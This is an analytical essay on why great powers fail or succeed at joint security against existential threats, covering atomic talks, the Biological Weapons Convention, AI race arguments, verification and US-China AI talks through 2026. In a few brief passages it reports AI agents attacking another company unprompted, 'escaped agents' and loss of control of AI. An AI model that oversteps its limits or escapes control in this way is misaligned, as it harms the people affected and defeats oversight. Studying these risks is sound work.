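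President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the UN, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", but he had made the plan harder for Moscow to accept by adding swift punishment for violators and an end to the Security Council veto on atomic matters. The plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States gave up little in the early stages, so Washington could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then walked away.

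The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, with states destroying all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect and each punishing violations under its own laws. Only the United States had such weapons at the time. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

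All three of Sears's variables were unfavourable. The balance of power was unstable because the United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb that would end at an unknown date. Two senior American science officials warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but most policymakers expected the monopoly to last much longer and saw no reason to trade it away. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

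In the United States, scientists who favoured international control faced opposition from the armed forces, which wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. The scientists also put much of their energy into a separate fight over whether civilians or soldiers would run the country's own atomic programme. That fight deepened party divisions, and Republicans who sided with the military on it tended to side with the military on international control too.

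Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb required extraordinary measures, and Joseph Stalin seems never to have considered the idea, according to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*. Much of the American public believed that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb unless someone gave away a single "atomic secret." Scientists repeatedly explained that the basic science was already public, but this had little effect.

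Zaidi and Dafoe add an obstacle that doesn't fit easily into any of Sears's three variables. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed Soviet military sites and industry to a country that might one day attack them. Stalin would have had this problem even if he had feared atomic weapons as much as Bohr did. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The case therefore fits Sears's theory but can't show which of his variables mattered most, or whether the inspection problem would have been enough by itself to prevent agreement.

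### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1968–1972

Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968. The following year President Richard Nixon unilaterally gave up the American programme, warning that such weapons could cause global epidemics and harm future generations. The Soviet Union had insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together, but dropped that condition in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons.

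Conditions were much more favourable this time. Each superpower could already destroy the other with nuclear weapons, so giving up biological ones would not change the balance between them. No part of the American armed forces depended on germ weapons as the air force depended on the bomb, and many planners doubted that weapons so sensitive to the weather would be of much use. Nixon said that biological weapons endangered everyone, but the United States also had a national interest in limiting them, because they might have given poorer countries a cheap way to threaten it.

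Other agreements from the same period suggest that stability mattered a great deal. The two superpowers signed a treaty limiting missile defences a month after the biological convention opened for signature. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which similarly argues that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. The missile-defence treaty is not among Sears's ten issues, but Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, in *Nathan Sears* (2023), suggests it as an excellent example of great-power cooperation that he would have liked to discuss with Sears.

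The convention also got further than the Baruch Plan because it required less of governments and included no inspectors. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The negotiators avoided the inspection problem of 1946 but left no reliable way to detect violations. Washington accepted this because it had already decided that it did not need biological weapons and could deter a biological attack with nuclear ones.

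Belfield doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, since the Soviet Union went on to violate it by running the largest biological weapons programme in history, the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

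By Sears's own definition, the convention failed for at least its first two decades, because the danger from the largest programme grew. It did establish a norm, since governments that want biological weapons now have to hide them. "Partial success" is a fair description, but the success was getting governments to agree that the weapons were unacceptable, which proved much easier than getting them all to stop.

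### AI from 2014

Sears's third case begins in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the idea of uncontrollable AI to many readers. Over the next few years, governments mostly treated AI as a source of national power, as China's 2017 plan and the American commission on AI and national security show. Sears classed AI as a failure of macrosecuritisation.

He finished the dissertation shortly before the release of ChatGPT and well before the extinction statement of 2023, so later events are a good test of his theory. More leaders did come to take the danger seriously. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects statements by American policymakers and experts about catastrophic risks from AI. Four senators, for example, published a framework for reducing extreme risks and wrote that many experts believe AI could one day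 help people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

Believing that a catastrophe is possible does not determine whether a politician will seek security with a rival or against it, though. A senator who fears AI-designed weapons can support a treaty with China or a ban on selling it chips. Max argues that strategic rivalry makes audiences more willing to accept security claims about AI across many areas, and cites visa limits on Chinese researchers as one result. If this is right, fear of AI alone would not bring the great powers together, because many people would turn it into fear of what a rival could do with AI.

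### Who speaks for humanity?

In *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?* (2023), Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry object to Sears's goal. They argue that describing humanity as endangered is not neutral, because somebody has to say who belongs to it, what it needs and who may act for it. Past governments excluded whole peoples from "humanity" or "civilisation", and used violence in the name of both. Even without such motives, treating everyone as one threatened species hides how unequally people cause dangers and suffer from them.

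Hobson and Corry also worry about how far emergency powers would reach if governments used them against risks as well as direct threats. They point to Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", in which he considers surveilling the entire planet to stop anyone from using a civilisation-ending technology. They fear most that a global security elite would pursue "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

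For example, Baruch spoke about the survival of mankind when he presented his plan, but the plan would have preserved the American nuclear lead through its early stages. Boudreaux and colleagues think Moscow rejected it as an attempt to secure American dominance. In a message that Belfield quotes, Sears himself asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted that his work had understated differences between people.

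These objections are better read as a warning about the design of any joint body. They do not show that the dangers are exaggerated or that states should face them separately. An agency with a narrow mandate, such as inspecting the largest AI data centres, would be easier to defend than one with a general power to protect the future. States without a frontier laboratory of their own would also need a say in running the agency.

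### Is time the missing explanation?

*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) argues that scholars have overlooked how governments understand time. A warning that something could end humanity implies that humanity's time may be finite, but the system of sovereign states rests on the assumption that political life will continue indefinitely. The warning therefore challenges the state system itself, and officials who work within that system tend to "eternalise" the danger, which means treating it as something humanity can live with forever. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find this pattern in the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992.

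Eternalising would explain how governments can describe a danger in apocalyptic terms and then set up a routine for managing it. It explains less well why some attempts go further than others. The superpowers failed to agree on atomic weapons in 1946 but reached agreement on biological weapons in 1972, although the state system was the same. Sears's variables did change between those dates, so they better explain the difference.

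*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) also deals with time, but in a way that fits Sears's theory more easily. It argues that there was no consensus on the threat when nuclear weapons were new and comparatively easy to give up. By the time people widely recognised the danger, armies, alliances and budgets depended on them. A low annual chance of nuclear war then let each generation leave the problem to the next. The paper argues that the same could happen with AI if aligning it (making it reliably do what people want) turns out to be a long struggle instead of a problem engineers solve once.

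### Three cases and three variables

Three detailed cases are too few to separate three variables. In 1946 all three variables pointed towards failure, and around 1970 all three pointed towards agreement, so a theory using any one of them alone would have fitted both cases equally well. The seven other issues help somewhat, but the climate emergency and global warming are hardly independent. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the atomic talks as a single observation that one large shock could have changed. They recommend learning more from how people made decisions during the talks than from the outcome.

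The theory can also become circular. If analysts infer that the national account "prevailed" from the fact that cooperation failed, they can't then use that account to explain the failure. They need to judge the variables from evidence that predates the outcome, such as private papers, budgets and intelligence estimates.

The two accounts may also contrast less sharply than they seem to. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, develops Sears's framework for nuclear politics and supports its aims, but argues that it will succeed only if states see it as serving their own national security. The Biological Weapons Convention supports this view, since Nixon was protecting American interests when he gave up weapons he also described as a danger to the world.

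### How far does the nuclear comparison hold for AI?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. The similarities they cite most often are that nuclear technology and AI both came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, matter to the balance of power, and could do enormous harm. The differences are at least as important for anyone who wants a joint limit on AI. The table combines points from Hatz's review and from Zaidi and Dafoe.

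| | Atomic energy in 1946 | Frontier AI in 2026 | Effect on a joint limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies | More organisations must comply |
| Physical input | Uranium | Advanced chips from a few suppliers | Helps, though chips emit no radiation and are easier to hide |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them | A single leak can undo a limit |
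| Evidence of danger | Two destroyed cities | Cyberattacks, escaped agents and laboratory tests | Easier to dispute |
| Civilian value | Hoped for but unproven | Already large | Restraint costs more |
| Strategic value | Levels off once a state can always retaliate | No obvious limit | Rivals have less reason to stop |

The most serious problem is that a slightly better AI model may always be worth having. With nuclear weapons, extra bombs brought little advantage once both superpowers could retaliate after any attack, and this gave them a natural point at which to negotiate. Because AI may offer no such point, Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" would look like.

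The inspection problem also applies to AI, but it may be more manageable than in 1946. Mauricio Baker, in a work Hatz reviews, argues that governments could reduce it to a level they have handled in nuclear treaties if they focus on chips and develop inspection methods early. Inspectors could count chips and check how much computing a data centre had done without reading a company's code, but they would learn much less about a small model copied from a large one.

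Some differences between AI and atomic research have also shrunk. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe wrote that AI research was more open and that its accident risks were subtle or even seemed far-fetched. By 2026, Anthropic had withheld a model from the public because it considered the model too dangerous, and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company without being instructed to.

Hatz mainly concludes that an analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ. Diplomats can learn from the Baruch Plan to avoid proposals that lock in one side's lead. Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project suggests that a country can't count on keeping its lead secret while it works on safety. The plan Oppenheimer helped write also shows that a government with a monopoly once seriously considered giving it up, which makes it harder to dismiss bold proposals for AI as unthinkable. These precedents don't establish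 how likely such proposals are to succeed.

### The three variables in 2026

The distribution of power is unfavourable to cooperation. Washington fears losing a narrow lead, and Beijing wants to end its dependence on American chips. A narrower gap would not necessarily help. Using a model of technology races that Hatz also reviews, Stafford and colleagues find that closely matched competitors can be especially dangerous.

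Domestic actors are more divided now than in 1946. Some American company heads and legislators want limits on AI, and scientists who share that view have gained access to senior officials in Beijing. But the American officials who control exports and the Chinese ministries responsible for technological self-reliance have more power over policy, and their work centres on competing with the other country.

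Leaders' beliefs are the least settled of the three variables. Trump dismisses the idea of an AI takeover, and it is unclear whether Xi's warnings about loss of control extend to runaway superintelligence. Beliefs can also change faster than the other two. A serious accident could convince both men of the danger within days, although it might equally convince each that the other side was to blame.

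On balance, the theory predicts that Washington and Beijing will agree on matters that don't affect their relative power, such as keeping dangerous tools from criminals, but will not limit their own frontier development. More talks or joint statements would not count against it. The clearest evidence against it would be a costly, verified limit on both countries' most advanced models. The two governments would have to agree to it while the balance of power was still shifting, security officials opposed the limit, and the leaders feared each other more than AI. If they reached such a limit by presenting it as national defence, the theory's three variables might still hold, but its claim that national and human security usually compete would look much weaker.

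Suppose both leaders came to fear AI more than each other, the balance of power settled, and the main domestic groups supported a limit, yet the two countries still could not agree. Sears's variables would then leave out the real obstacle. Inspection would be the first explanation to examine, especially if the negotiators had agreed on the limit and failed only over how to check it.

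## When does a national-security framing help cooperation, and when does it block it?

The American government cited national security when it kept the atomic bomb in 1946 and when it gave up biological weapons in 1969, so the same framing can support rivalry or restraint. Much depends on what leaders expect to gain by getting ahead and how much they fear a disaster. It also matters whether they can find out what the other side is doing.

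### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument that the United States must be first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His main illustration is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed Iraq's army, the world's fourth largest, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000.

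Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent AI to do research so fast that a century of military progress would take less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. He thinks the leading country might even be able to find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. China was behind in 2024, but he thought it could catch up by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms or finished models. A dictator who built superintelligence first could use obedient machines to put down every future revolt, and so might rule permanently.

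Aschenbrenner also takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously, and uses it as a second argument for a lead. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to make its systems safer, but a lead of two months would leave no time for caution. (Amodei's September 2026 essay also relies on a lead to make room for a slowdown.) Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful", because any government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand the value of winning. In his account, once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

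The plan is weakest in the years before that offer. Aschenbrenner himself writes that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous", since each country would have only a short time to disable its rival's computing clusters before falling behind for good. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept his assumptions and argue that racing would then be self-defeating, because if superintelligence could cancel out China's nuclear deterrent, China would have good reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished.

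Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand the stakes, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or China might think it could win, in which case the race would be close and the United States would not have a comfortable lead. They also doubt that a victorious United States would stay democratic, because the few people in charge of the system would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans.

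### Does talk of a race create one?

In his 2024 essay *Against Aschenbrenner*, Gideon Futerman objects that Aschenbrenner presents as a forecast what is partly a campaign. By his count, *Situational Awareness* mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, and it mostly presents China, not the technology, as the threat. If American officials accept this framing, they may fund a crash programme that would otherwise be too expensive. Chinese officials would notice and respond, starting a real race.

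Security agencies have believed in nonexistent races before. Futerman points to the Manhattan Project, which continued after Germany's bomb effort had failed, and to the "missile gap" that Americans feared during the Cold War. He also doubts that a government would ever give up some of its lead for safety, since it would have to persuade the same security agencies it had convinced that national survival depends on staying ahead.

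The worry is older than Aschenbrenner's essay. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) assessed the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) similarly criticized talk of an "AI arms race". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger argument, that the US-China race was a fiction from the start. On this account, the real race is among companies, most of them American, and many of the people who talk about China benefit from looser rules. Abiri thinks the narrative also weakens diplomacy by reducing international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle".

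But rivalry may exist regardless of how people describe it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recognised that race rhetoric reflected real changes, including China's stated ambition to lead the world in AI. New products have also caused alarm, as when ChatGPT worried Beijing and DeepSeek worried Washington. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat leading American systems on several benchmarks. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the United States was in danger of losing the race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Sacks already opposed regulation and the news was useful to him, but the model's results did not depend on his rhetoric.

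People disagree partly because they use "race" to mean several different things. Chinese and American companies clearly compete for customers, and both governments want a general technological advantage. Katzke and Futerman point out that a country can pursue such an advantage without rushing to build superintelligence. There is much less evidence that China has begun to do that. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet appear bent on it. Futerman's warning is therefore strongest against a state-led crash programme, since an American one could give China a reason to start its own. Aschenbrenner would answer that China's leaders will decide to start one anyway as models improve, and that waiting for proof would waste the American lead.

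### A game with two states

A simple game shows how these arguments fit together. Two states, A and B, each choose between racing to superintelligence and holding back. A state that races alone gains 4 from its lead, and the other state loses 4. If both race, neither gets ahead. Racing also creates a chance of disaster, such as a loss of control, which costs each state an amount *L* no matter who caused it. The chance is *p*₁ if one state races and *p*₂ if both do. The payoffs are:

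- 0 for each state if both hold back
- 4 − *p*₁*L* for a state that races alone, and −4 − *p*₁*L* for the other
- −*p*₂*L* for each state if both race

The numbers in the table are only illustrative. Each pair gives A's payoff first.

| | *L* = 20, risks of 10% and 20% | *L* = 100, risks of 10% and 20% | *L* = 40, risks of 15% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A races | 2, −6 | −6, −14 | −2, −10 |
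| Only B races | −6, 2 | −14, −6 | −10, −2 |
| Both race | −4, −4 | −20, −20 | −8, −8 |
| Best choice | Race, whatever the other does | Hold back, whatever the other does | Do what the other does |

When *L* is 20, A does better by racing whether B holds back (2 instead of 0) or races (−4 instead of −6). The same is true for B, so both race and end up with −4, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both held back. In this prisoner's dilemma, an unenforced promise to hold back does little, because each state would gain by breaking it. When *L* is 100, disaster is so bad that neither state would race even if the other did.

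With *L* at 40 and risks of 15 and 20 per cent, each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it describes superintelligence best. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. In this clear case of the security dilemma, two governments that both want restraint could still race because neither trusts the other.

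The national-security framing mainly raises the value of being ahead. If both governments in the trust dilemma came to value a lead at 8 instead of 4, the payoff would be 2 for racing alone and −14 for being left behind, so racing would be the best choice whatever the other side did. Calling the other state an enemy also lowers trust. The existential-risk framing raises *L*, and sometimes the probabilities too. In the same dilemma, once *L* passes 80, holding back is best whatever the other side does.

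In terms of this game, Katzke and Futerman argue that the 4 and *L* rise together, because a system able to defeat any army would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of. If both numbers double, every payoff doubles and the best choice stays the same. So believing that superintelligence would be decisive isn't enough to show that racing is wise.

Aschenbrenner's safety argument is about the probabilities instead. He thinks one country with a comfortable lead would be much safer than two in a close race. Suppose the risk is 5 per cent if one state races and 20 per cent if both do, and *L* is 40. A state that races alone gets 2 and the one that gives way gets −6, but if both race, each gets −8. Game theorists call this a game of chicken. It fits Aschenbrenner's plan, in which China accepts a deal once it sees that it can't win. But China can do the same calculation and try to make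 the United States give way first.

A government that cares only about survival may also choose to race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they do not. If these leaders regard a Chinese superintelligence as no better than losing control, racing looks safer. An agreement that China was likely to keep would reverse the choice by bringing the 20 per cent chance below 10 per cent.

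Real governments don't know the numbers and may disagree about them. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that current tests of models' abilities are imprecise. Both sides could therefore think they were ahead and go to war expecting to win. Some analysts, such as the political scientist James Fearon, think countermeasures would protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence, but leaders who feared otherwise might still strike early in a crisis.

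The game also leaves out everyone outside the race. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) points out that racing governments take risks with the citizens of neutral countries, and gives the example of criminals who stole and used cyberweapons the American government had made. A neutral state bears its share of *L* with no chance of winning the 4, so it has a strong interest in restraint, but it has no move in the game.

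### When protecting one country protects others

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells apply Buzan and Wæver's work on macrosecuritisation to AI. They argue that national security measures also improve global security when states agree on what is in danger and what threatens it, but reduce it when states see each other as the threat.

Biological weapons are the clearest case of a national-security framing helping cooperation. A government that fears terrorists might require developers to limit the help their models give with biology, and companies that sell DNA to screen orders more carefully. It would do this to protect its own citizens, but other countries would be safer too because diseases cross borders. One government can also start without waiting for a treaty, as the United States did when it gave up its biological weapons. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that states could deal with shared risks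 separately at first and negotiate later about whatever they can't handle alone.

Protecting model weights is a mixed case. An American rule that made companies guard their weights against Chinese spies would also make theft harder for criminals and terrorists. China would share that benefit without having agreed to anything.

Very strong security can have the opposite effect. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma in which successful espionage lets rivals keep pace with an American project, while a project that spies can't penetrate may provoke an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) finds a similar problem in proposals for states to slow one another down by threatening sabotage. Each project would need security strong enough to keep model weights from terrorists, but weak enough for rival governments to monitor the project and interfere with it. A laboratory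 could easily upset this balance by improving its security.

A national-security framing blocks cooperation mainly when it leads to militarisation or pre-emptive attack. If each government develops AI to gain a military advantage, every improvement on one side is a loss for the other, and both have reason to spend more and test less. In the extreme case, a state that is falling behind bombs its rival's data centres. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the runners-up regularly went to war. The players' choices depended on the game's rules, so this is only weak evidence about real governments, but it shows that reasonable people can persuade themselves to launch such an attack.

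Two governments can also fear the same AI capability without agreeing on the threat. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, warned that AI could turn software flaws into weapons against Chinese infrastructure. He singled out models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). American officials worried about the same kind of attack and about those models reaching China. Each government had its own reason to prevent AI-assisted hacking, but also a reason to want the best hacking tools for itself.

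Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that what a government says it is protecting matters less than how it describes the threat and which measures it takes. A practical test of a measure is whether Americans would be safer if China copied it. They would be safer if Chinese companies screened DNA orders, and probably also if Chinese AI laboratories guarded their model weights from terrorists, though Washington would then find it harder to follow Chinese progress. They would be in much more danger if China adopted a policy of attacking foreign data centres.

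### Could anyone check?

An agreement to hold back on AI can work only if each side knows roughly what the other is doing. According to Associated Press, David Sacks told Fox News in September 2026 that this was impossible with China. Unlike in the Cold War, he said, "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Some researchers share part of his doubt. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to artificial general intelligence and proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

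Sacks had been more confident about checking hardware in 2025, when he argued that smuggling American chips was harder than people thought. PC Gamer reported him saying that server racks are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so it is easy to verify that they are where they should be. The two statements are compatible, because an inspector can know where a rack is without knowing what it is computing. But checking an agreement would start with finding the large data centres, and by his own account that part is not very hard.

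Katzke and Futerman suggest combining several methods, so that a cheat who got past one might still fail against another.

| Method | What it could reveal | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, and monitoring of power use and supply chains | Large data centres and major construction | Shows little about what the chips are doing, and could miss work spread over many small sites |
| Controls built into chips | How, where or how much a chip is used | Would not cover chips without them, and an owner might tamper with them |
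| Outside auditors | What a developer is training and how it tests the result | Could expose commercial or military secrets |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false reports | Unreliable, especially where the state punishes leaks severely |

The danger that inspectors will expose secrets was also a problem in the atomic talks of 1946. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman use, think this danger is the main reason arms treaties are rare. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the problem is worst when military and civilian uses look alike and when a technology is already used throughout the armed forces and the economy.

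By that standard, a treaty on AI in general would have little chance. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about a narrow treaty on superintelligence. They expect that building a superintelligence would require the very largest data centres, which would distinguish it from most civilian work, and nothing would yet depend on a system that had not been built. They admit that control would be harder if training were spread across many sites or if better algorithms needed less computing.

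Another difficulty is that the companies trying to build superintelligence also sell models to the public. An inspector who found AI agents writing code in a commercial data centre might not be able to tell whether they were working for a bank or designing the next frontier model. Limits on the size of training runs would be much easier to check than limits on how far companies may use AI to improve AI.

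However, verification doesn't have to be perfect. Katzke and Futerman explain that in a trust dilemma, a state needs less confidence that its rival will hold back as the danger of racing grows. If *L* in the third column of the payoff table rises from 40 to 60, A should hold back as long as it thinks B is more than about 17 per cent likely to do the same.

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, fairly modest inspections might be enough to deter cheating. Suppose *L* is 20 and both states have promised to hold back. A state that cheats gets 2 if nobody notices. If the other side finds out early enough to catch up, both end up racing and the cheater gets −4. A state therefore does worse by cheating than by holding back if the chance of timely detection is above one in three.

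Aschenbrenner's best argument against a treaty concerns how quickly inspectors must detect cheating. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so a cheat who built a few more gained little. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, inspectors could discover a secret project and still be too late. An AI agreement would therefore be safest if it began well before either side was close to superintelligence, or if it set the limit low enough that a cheat would need a long time to gain a decisive lead.

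Supporters of strict limits admit that much of the technical work remains. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI. In May 2025 they published a list of about 400 research questions, including what computing would have to be monitored by governments after a halt and how to make sure that known data centres were complying. Their admission is stronger evidence than a sceptic's doubt would be, because they favour a halt and have reason to call it feasible.

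Sacks is therefore right that no government could now confidently check a broad Chinese promise to slow AI down, but he is wrong if he means that nothing can be checked. Checks on a limit for very large training runs could begin with satellites and chip-sales records, and the agencies best equipped to use them are the ones that distrust China most. China also wants evidence. Before Trump and Xi's planned September meeting, a social media account linked to Chinese state media said that the United States must first show that safety rules work on its own companies, according to the Associated Press. American law could help provide that evidence by giving outside inspectors access to American laboratories, which would also let researchers test inspection methods before asking China to accept them.

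## What have the United States and China agreed about frontier AI?

When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, their governments had agreed to hold talks and to open a channel for warnings about AI incidents. During Joe Biden's presidency, they had also reached an understanding that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They had no agreement to inspect each other's AI laboratories and had set no limit that inspectors could check.

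### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments' experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America and Oceania department led the Chinese side. Two technology officials, one from the National Security Council and one from the State Department, led the American side. China also sent officials responsible for science, industry and the internet, but its choice of a diplomat to lead them suggests that it saw the meeting largely as a matter of relations with the United States.

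At the 2024 U.S.-China talks on AI, American officials raised the danger of runaway AI, and Chinese officials raised export controls. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) describes a candid exchange about how each country approaches AI safety. The Chinese account includes a complaint about American "restrictions and suppression" and a call for the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance. For Beijing, the complaint was relevant to the talks because export controls and AI safety both fall under *anquan*, a word that means both "safety" and "security".

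The two governments issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the make-up of the delegations helped stall the talks, and recommends that future delegations pair senior officials with technical experts.

When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China, US launch AI dialogue*, in Concordia AI's newsletter, presents this as a result of the Geneva talks. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment, and American officials had been urging China to match it.

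Both countries gave up little in the Lima understanding, since neither had said it wanted to let AI launch nuclear weapons. The understanding also covers only the final decision to use them. A president could comply fully and still order a strike because an AI system had mistaken a satellite launch for an attack. But both governments included the commitment in their published statements, so each can hold the other to the same wording.

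### Talks restart in Beijing

Trump returned to office two months after Lima, and the governments held no further formal talks on AI risk until 2026. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May that year, a month after Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release. On 19 May China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, named future talks on "AI protocols" as one of the visit's three most important achievements. The other two concerned trade and investment.

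In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the two governments planned to discuss AI before Xi's visit to the United States. They did so during trade negotiations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the teams, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in Taiwan's United Daily News.

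Responsibility for the AI talks had thus moved from diplomats and technology advisers to the officials who negotiate tariffs. This has some advantages, because Bessent and He are senior, meet often and have their leaders' attention. But they also bargain over soybeans, rare earths and chips, which makes it easier for either side to delay talks about AI accidents when it is unhappy about something else. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend keeping export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the AI talks. That will be hard if the same two officials handle all of these issues.

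### Two texts from the Washington summit

Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the main agreement so far. The White House published its version as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passage on AI. China published its version through Xinhua as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of the eight.

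| | Washington's text | Beijing's text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No such agreement in the list |

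Since "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI, the two texts probably cover the same systems. In the researchers' narrower sense, however, a channel for "SI incidents" would not cover an ordinary AI agent that broke into a bank. This difference could cause a dispute if either government had to warn the other about incidents, because an official who wanted to stay silent could say that the incident didn't qualify. Neither text requires such warnings, so the difference has little practical effect for now.

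The leaders also described the purpose of the talks differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. He also said they should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Because China can't freely buy the best chips, this was an argument against export controls as well as an offer to cooperate.

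After Xi left, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He estimated the American lead at a year or more and said that a country in the lead doesn't open up its work to others. Earlier that month, Senator Ted Cruz had estimated the lead at about six months.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks Trump's confidence in America's lead in AI makes it easier for him to approve talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If Chan is right, American support for the talks is fragile, because a very strong Chinese model could make them look like a concession.

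Beijing did not present the dialogue as a replacement for the UN. When a reporter asked whether a two-country mechanism was closer to the American idea of governance, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026).

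### Bessent's plan for the dialogue

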